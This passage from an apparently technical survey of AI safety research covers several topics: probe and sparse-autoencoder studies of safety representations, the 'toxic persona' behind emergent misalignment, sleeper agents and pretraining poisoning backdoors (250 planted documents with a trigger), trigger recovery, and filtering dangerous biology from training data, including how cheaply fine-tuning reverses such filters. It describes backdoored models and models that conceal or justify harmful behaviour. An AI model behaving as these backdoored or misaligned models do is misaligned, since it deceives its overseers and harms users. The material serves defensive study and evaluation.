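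The table gives each successor's change in AUC relative to the same probe on its base model. Rotation is the angle between the base model's "safety direction" and the successor's, where the safety direction is the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC change on XSTest | AUC change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
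| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

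The largest drop was 0.015, and most of the changes were gains. A fixed probe keeps working even when the direction it depends on has turned by 30 degrees, because it measures position along one line and ignores movement at right angles to it.

Let u be the base model's safety direction, with length 1. After a rotation by θ, the successor's direction is

u′ = (cos θ)u + (sin θ)n,

where n is perpendicular to u. If the average safe and unsafe prompts lie a distance D apart along u′, a probe that measures only along u finds them D cos θ apart. At 30 degrees this is 87 per cent of the full distance, and at 35 degrees it is 82 per cent.

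The effect on AUC is smaller still. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Reducing d to 87 per cent of that value gives 1.57, which lowers the AUC only to about 0.87.

On the distilled models, the real probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent calculated from the angles alone. A trained probe's weight vector is not identical to the difference of means, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that barely affect its score. The successors' prompts were also slightly easier to separate. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probe did on the base.

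An angle of 35 degrees is also small for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The rotation isn't specific to safety, since distillation rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built these from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

The experiment provides limited evidence because the probes were trained on 450 prompts, the eight XSTest results share most of their training data, and the chat models received raw text without their usual conversation format. The threshold also needs rechecking after transfer, because on the distilled models the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who releases or audits a base model, as long as the later training is of this ordinary kind.

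### From detection to use

Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that information about a concept is present in the model, and the model may not use that information. To establish that the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the concept's representation and observe a matching change in behaviour.

A model can recognise a harmful request and still reply safely, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. A user asked a Llama chat model for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score, 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe replies correctly gave it a low one, 0.069. Across the whole test, the second probe had an AUC of 0.983 from the prompt alone, so activations can predict behaviour if the probe's training labels describe behaviour. But when Li and colleagues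 used three intervention methods to estimate which parts of the network cause the behaviour, the methods disagreed in all four model families.

What a detector measures also depends on its position in the text. Mishra and colleagues compared detectors at the end of the user's request with detectors at the last token before the reply. To separate recognition of harm from the decision to refuse, they looked at requests that some models refused and others answered. The score at the end of the request depended little on whether the particular model went on to refuse, while the score just before the reply followed that model's decision. The later detector caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 32 per cent for the model's own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. However, because its score is tied to the model's decision, it is a poor independent check on that decision.

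A model may also represent a concept clearly but hardly use it for the decision in question. Reblitz-Richardson found that a probe detected moral content in OLMo-3 with 100 per cent accuracy at every training stage examined. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests to see what the chat model's refusals depended on. Swapping more of the moral content had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. Llama's refusals did depend on broader moral content, so the OLMo-3 result does not hold for every model.

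Deception probes have a related weakness. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that existing probes often give false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recited falsehoods. They seem to respond to untrue statements whether or not the speaker intends to deceive.

### Features learned without labels

A probe can find only the concept that its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation h from a few entries in a very large dictionary. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used, the two steps are

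z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z is much longer than h, but TopK sets all except its k largest entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared error of the reconstruction. Because so few entries can be active for each token, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Python code. The corresponding column of W_dec is the feature's direction in activation space, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts on which it is most active.

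Galichin and colleagues trained such autoencoders on six base models, with 65,536 features and 100 active at a time, and applied them to the chat versions. On chat text, the base models' activations were about 5 per cent harder to reconstruct. Switching to the chat models added only another 2 to 3 per cent. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their base versions' training data already included a lot of conversation.

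Fine-tuning leaves the dictionary mostly intact but changes how the model uses it, a change Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. They compared the features active in the base and chat models on tokens whose activations differed substantially between the two. Shared features made up only 10% to 50% of all features active in either model.

In Gemma 2 2B, researchers picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. From each list they built an approximation of the chat model's refusal direction and added it to the chat model's activations on harmless requests. The version from the chat list caused refusals about half the time, and the version from the base list less than 5 per cent of the time. A developer who watched only the features that signalled harm in the base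 model would therefore have missed most of those that signalled it in the chat model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studies models that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow material such as insecure code or bad medical advice. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the base model of GPT-4o, using text similar to its pretraining data. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active for each token. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased.

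To test causation, the researchers next added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the activations and checked whether GPT-4o's answers became malicious. Ten features stood out, several of them connected with sarcasm. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary web text on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about their attacks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

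The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. It rose when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the behavioural test. That makes it a promising early warning, at least for this kind of failure.

Because the autoencoder learned from base-model activations, the toxic persona feature existed in the base model before the harmful fine-tuning. This fits the idea that later training shifts an alignment prior already present in the base model. But the steering tests used post-trained models, so they do not show how much the feature influences the base model's text. The search was also fairly easy because the researchers already knew which misbehaviour to look for. Someone auditing an unfamiliar base model would have 2.1 million features and little indication of which to test.

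### Triggers planted in pretraining data

Some harmful behaviour doesn't show up in ordinary tests. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training documents that teach the model to misbehave only after a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so the model passes them.

Pretraining is exposed to data poisoning because much of its text comes from web pages that anyone can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many pages an attacker would need to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model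 produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which is easy to measure in a base model.

The attack was detected by comparing the perplexity of continuations with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by at least 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not succeed.

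The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 planted documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. An attacker who expected a filter to remove 99 per cent of bad documents could plant 25,000 so that 250 would remain.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia 6.9B and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar-looking strings did not cause the switch, so a tester who tried one would have missed the backdoor. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps weakened the backdoor slowly, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

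Finding an unknown trigger is sometimes possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that exploits models' tendency to memorise training examples. The method extracts memorised text from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the output and on the network's attention patterns. When the backdoor produced a fixed output, the method identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It was less reliable when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt.

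*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, reports that one method, ranking candidate strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour, found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked. The method requires a list of candidates that includes the trigger, and some idea of what the bad behaviour is. Three other methods, which used the model's gradients to build a string step by step, never found the trigger and produced strings that would jailbreak the model even without the backdoor.

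*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a Llama 2 model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt starts with a special deployment tag. The method produced phrases about being deployed, but none of them triggered the backdoor. Even so, an investigator would have learned from them which subject to explore.

Probes can detect misbehaviour even when the trigger is unknown. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Their probe was the difference between the model's mean activations on contrasting answers that did not contain the trigger, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Tsatsos reports that probes of this kind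 detected with an AUC above 0.99 that a model was about to misbehave. Tsatsos also reports that the probe directions carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals built on the same base model, but not from one base model to another.

Those backdoors came from deliberate fine-tuning, and the harmful behaviour was obviously connected with danger. A base model that has learned from 250 web pages to produce gibberish may have no such connection for the probe to find. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), the same kind of probe also barely distinguished an honest model from a "fanatic" one trained to justify its harmful behaviour as right. A contrast between admitting and denying danger presumably fails there because the model does not represent its behaviour as dangerous.

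## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data

The simplest way to keep a base model from learning something is to leave it out of the training text. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to choose which ones to drop. It will miss some dangerous documents, which the model will still learn from, and it will drop some harmless ones that contain useful knowledge.

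### Keywords first, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages so that the stage needing more compute would process only a small part of the corpus. They began with 15,231 papers that the WMDP-Bio team had collected on the subjects of its test. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were just as common in general biology, which left 6,178. Some of these were still quite ordinary, such as "bioinformatics".

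A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This check needs only a text search on ordinary processors, and it cleared 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents.

The remaining documents go to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues made it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small network that reads text in both directions, on 198,184 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, but dangerous facts on the web might also appear in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and one suspicious chunk is enough to remove the whole document. A chunk counts as suspicious if the classifier gives it at least a 1.05 per cent chance of being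 dangerous.

Building this filter and running both stages over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²², so the filter added 0.83 per cent to the computation.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter uses no classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of midtraining documents. Their weak filter also uses keywords alone during pretraining, but in midtraining it uses the classifier to keep some of the documents flagged by keywords, so it removes only 4.96 per cent.

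### Precision and recall at web scale

On a labelled test set of papers and web pages, the keyword list removed 98 per cent of the dangerous documents (its recall). Of all the documents it removed, 44 per cent were dangerous (its precision).

The precision would be much lower on the web, because dangerous documents are much rarer there than in that test set, where they made up over a third of the total. The pretraining corpus had about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a rate chosen purely for illustration, there would be 410,000 dangerous documents. The keyword list flags 8.42 per cent of the corpus, or about 34.5 million documents, and at 98 per cent recall only 402,000 of these would be dangerous. A classifier that confirms 95 per cent of the dangerous documents it receives and clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones would then flag about 382,000 dangerous documents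 and 3.4 million harmless ones, a precision of about 10 per cent.

| Filter (illustrative) | Dangerous removed | Dangerous missed | Harmless removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 402,000 | 8,000 | 34.1 million | 1.2% | 98% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 382,000 | 28,000 | 3.4 million | 10% | 93% |

The classifier spares almost 31 million harmless documents from removal but lets through 20,000 more dangerous ones. Although precision improved, nine out of ten removed documents were still harmless.

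The only way to find out whether 28,000 missed documents are too many is to train a model and measure how much it learns from them. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger with only 250 documents, but this does not show that filtering fails if it misses any documents. Their documents all trained the same simple behaviour, while dangerous papers on the web cover many different subjects.

### What the filtered models lost

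O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The models trained on filtered data repeated a little of it to reach the same total. The table shows percentage scores on the two versions of WMDP-Bio that are harder to guess, where random guessing would score 25%, and the average score on four tests of general knowledge and comprehension.

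| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Robust multiple choice | Fill-in-the-blank | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The apparent gains of one or two points are weak evidence that filtering helps, since there was only one model per setting.

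Filtering substantially reduced the models' biology knowledge but did not eliminate it. Every filtered model scored close to chance on the fill-in-the-blank version of the test. They still kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because knowing legitimate biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers.

The test also favoured the filter, because the filter's keywords came from papers in the same collection from which WMDP-Bio's questions were drawn. A developer would probably do worse with a danger for which nobody has assembled such a collection.

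A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a particular abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which acts on the finished model, impaired this ability, so it complements filtering. But no defence the researchers tested, alone or together with others, withstood an attack that combined several methods.

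This is a real gap for an open-weight model, although someone who has already found the right passage may gain little from having a model read it. It could be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer could connect a database of sensitive biology for vetted users and leave it disconnected for everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information to the midtraining data, hoping that dangerous knowledge would be harder to teach to a model trained on falsehoods than to one that simply lacked the knowledge. They used a language model to rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the biological content of the false papers helped the models guess.

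### Retraining a filtered model

The stronger claim for filtering is that it makes models resist tampering. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. They made two passes through 24,453 papers, a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, some of which had also been trained to withstand disturbances to their activations.

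The filtered models resisted attempts to train the dangerous knowledge back in for more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies. A plausible explanation is that post-training safeguards hide knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training uncovers it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

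O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that the effects of filtering last through fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning uses general text.

The need for 10,000 training steps is a smaller obstacle to a determined attacker than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost under $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, because producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and assembling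 hazardous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how the quality of the text affects the attack, so it is hard to judge how much protection the difficulty of getting good text gives.

Filtering gives little protection when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. The filtered models made worse predictions about viral proteins than unfiltered models did, and the gap widened with model size, while predictions about other proteins stayed nearly the same. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, which will deter very few people who already have the data and the skill. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models better.

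### Anthropic's choice of classifier

The size of a web corpus also limits how much computation a classifier can use on each document. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared six methods of identifying text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely a document mentioned items from a list of dangerous names. Another compared the predictions of two language models, one of them specialised in weapons text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better. The method that needed the most computation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, to judge whether a document broke a written set of rules. The compromise was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

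They ranked most of these by F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.98, has an F1 of 0.61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the small model was the obvious candidate.

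Chen and colleagues then tried adding a second check to the filter. A list of dangerous names made no consistent difference. Having a prompted model review the documents, the method that had ranked first, made the results worse. The resulting language model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without any filter.

The likely reason is that a language model wrote the test set, because no labelled documents existed. Its harmless documents were answers to school and college science questions, and its harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions. Real web pages are messier than either, so a high F1 on generated documents is a poor guide to how well a filter will work on real data. A developer needs to train at least a small model on the filtered data before trusting the filter.

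With the small classifier alone, the share of weapons questions answered correctly fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chance was 25 per cent, so the model kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

of its lead over guessing. This is the 33 per cent reduction that Chen and colleagues report. There was no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics.

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 35 to 50 per cent of the lead on the multiple-choice questions that are harder to guess. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is rough. In absolute terms, the Anthropic effect is under three percentage points, and the model knew little about weapons to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

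### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents wastes harmless text because documents mix subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used a corpus that includes a web article about growing vegetables in water, which mentions E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter can only keep or remove the whole article, including that sentence. Keeping the sentence may matter because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English pages that quoted it.

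Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine, which small models can learn well enough to test, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of related biology.

They compared two ways of doing this. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The training loss becomes

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

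where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the text, so the model never reads it either. Loss masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but it lets the model use medical words as context and so learn something about them.

#### Labelling the tokens

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and nobody has a large collection of such labels. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Language models wrote a short description of each of the autoencoder's features and judged which descriptions were medical. Discarding features with unreliable descriptions left 600 medical features.

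A token counted as medical if two or more of these features were at least four standard deviations above their usual activity on it. The two-feature requirement reduced false alarms from features that respond vaguely to health. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counted as medical and not just its last word.

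Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier is a linear probe on two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It needs both directions because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the word that shows which is meant may come after it. Half of the small models' training text came from medical papers, which helped them distinguish the two meanings. On web documents, the final version had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on the larger, general-purpose ModernBERT.

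#### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text after filtering out between 3 and 50 per cent of its tokens. Token filtering harmed the prediction of biology text less than document filtering did when both harmed the prediction of medical text equally.

They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, based on an estimate of how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation that model had received. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

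These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A factor of 30 in computation is therefore a factor of about 5.5 in size, and a factor of 7,000 is about 84. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 21 million. The smallest model they trained for this comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 seems to be an extrapolation and is best read as "thousands".

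The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knows at the end of pretraining, not how much extra computation an attacker would need to teach it medicine.

Other tests confirm that the filtered models really lacked medical knowledge. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them wrote in a free-form answer that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models showed no visible loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

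#### Wrong labels

Filtering at this level is sensitive to mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes nearly all medical text, along with a good deal of other text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, though its general performance will be somewhat worse. This approach also requires spare text, which a developer short of good data may not have.

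The labels can be fairly coarse. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the sentence or document it came from, the token classifier was only slightly worse. This is encouraging for subjects in which no autoencoder has suitable features, since labelling documents is much easier than labelling individual tokens.

#### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

Models that have seen less toxic text tend to be worse at identifying it. Similarly, a model that knows no medicine might be bad at recognising medical questions, and therefore hard to train to refuse them.

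Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not start refusing ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it has not, which is easier than judging whether familiar words form an insult. As this explanation implies, they also found that filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all questions on a removed subject, but would struggle to make it answer questions on one part of the subject and refuse those on another.

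#### How hard it is to undo

Rathi and Radford attacked their largest models by fine-tuning them on medical text. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison between token and document filtering with models of up to about 1 billion parameters and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. Token-filtered models needed 1.3 to 2.2 times as much medical text as document-filtered ones to match an unfiltered model's loss.

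They got much better results by using the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Its performance on biology questions fell slightly further than with document filtering, but less than with token filtering.

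In absolute terms, however, reversing either method took little text. Reversing document filtering in that model took about 100,000 tokens, and reversing the suppression took 2.1 million, about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter had withstood training on hundreds of millions of tokens. Much of this difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and learning how such papers are written takes less text than learning enough facts to answer questions about them. Comparisons of tamper resistance therefore depend on what each study counted as recovery.

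### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Keyword filters and classifiers both select documents by subject, on the assumption that models learn a subject from text about it. Rathi and Radford point out that some text on a subject teaches a model nothing new, while other text contributes to a dangerous skill without mentioning it.

Data attribution estimates a document's effect directly. In its simplest form, let z be a training document and q an example of the unwanted behaviour, such as a harmful answer. One training step on z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. To a first approximation, the loss on q then changes by

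ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q)·∇L(z).

If the dot product is large and positive, training on z makes the harmful answer more probable, and z is a candidate for removal. Influence functions refine the estimate by accounting for the curvature of the loss around the current weights, which takes much more compute.

There is little evidence that attribution beats a classifier. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports a case in which removing the 30 examples ranked highest by attribution made a retrained model safer than removing the top 30 picked by WildGuard, a classifier of harmful requests and replies. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) treats WildGuard as a strong baseline. It labelled all of that study's bad advice unsafe, but its underlying probabilities were quite informative about which examples were worse. In *Concept Influence* (2026), simpler filters based on vectors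 did about as well as attribution with roughly a tenth of the computation.

All three studies filtered fine-tuning data, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training on it once, so attribution with a full-size model would roughly double the compute needed for pretraining, while the two-stage filter added less than 1 per cent.

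Another approach, which takes less compute, is to look for documents that activate a feature already linked to the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) started with 23 features of open models that made the models' answers malicious when artificially strengthened, much like the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. They ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

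It is unclear whether deleting such pages would help. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on them, lightly reformatted as answers to prompts. The models gave malicious answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on conversations that a language model wrote on the same themes produced malicious answers up to 10.8 per cent of the time, with few incoherent answers. The pages may still have helped to form the features during pretraining, which can teach things that a short fine-tuning run cannot. Testing this would require pretraining a model without the pages, which nobody has done.

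Keywords and a classifier remain the practical choice for filtering factual knowledge, because a document's subject is a good guide to what a model learns from it. Attribution would be more valuable for tendencies, because the text responsible for a tendency may have no common subject. However, no one has yet shown that removing the text that attribution links to a tendency changes the base model.

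### What developers report

Only an organisation that runs its own pretraining can filter the data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this approach requires large amounts of computing and data, as well as access to the training pipeline. Running the filter itself takes little computing, but each test of a filter means training another model. A $476,000 computing contract covered O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs, and their models were far smaller than a leading laboratory's.

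Several developers say they filter their pretraining data. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, states that the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), about the same models, adds that OpenAI cut the share of several biology datasets by about half. This is blunter than filtering and presumably removes some harmless biology text too.

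Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Accounts of general-purpose models tend to be vaguer. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had said precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the result. In an experiment published the same month, Anthropic reported its methods and scores but not the size of the model, the amount of text removed or whether its released models use the filter. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", a description that does not specify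 whether text about weapons is removed.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge is not yet standard even for large open-weight models, where it would matter most. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, but postponed filters for specific harms until future models.

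## Toxic text: removing it, rewriting it or labelling it

Abusive text is easier to find than text about pathogens, and developers have long filtered it out of pretraining data. A base model trained on less abuse writes less of it. But the model may also be worse at recognising abuse and harder to correct in post-training, so some researchers would rewrite or label harmful passages instead of removing them.

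### Deleting toxic sentences

Some of the best evidence for deletion comes from models small enough to pretrain many times. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used 100 million words of transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar material. That is roughly as many words as a 13-year-old may have heard or read. One training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a similar older model.

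Even in this corpus, automatic classifiers flagged 3.39 per cent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery deleted them all and trained a new model. Its bias, averaged over CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, fell clearly, while its scores for grammar and world knowledge fell slightly. As a control, they deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences instead. Performance fell by the same amount but bias did not fall as much, so the smaller corpus cannot explain the drop in bias.

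Toxic sentences probably mention women, Muslims or gay people more often than random sentences do, so deleting them may also remove many mentions of these groups. The control does not rule this out as an explanation for the result. A stricter control would delete polite sentences about the same groups. The two bias tests also have the data-quality problems described earlier, and the researchers did not repeat training with different random seeds for this intervention, only for another one. Still, the experiment directly tests something that earlier work had mostly assumed.

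### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. Up to 20 per cent, more 4chan text made the base models more toxic but also easier to detoxify.

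#### Entanglement

Their explanation starts from a shortage of space. A network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular. Pushing an activation along one direction then moves it along others too. For N concepts whose directions v₁ … v_N have length 1, Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

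Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ·vⱼ|,

its largest overlap with any other concept. Zero means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others. The absolute value is there because two opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two identical ones.

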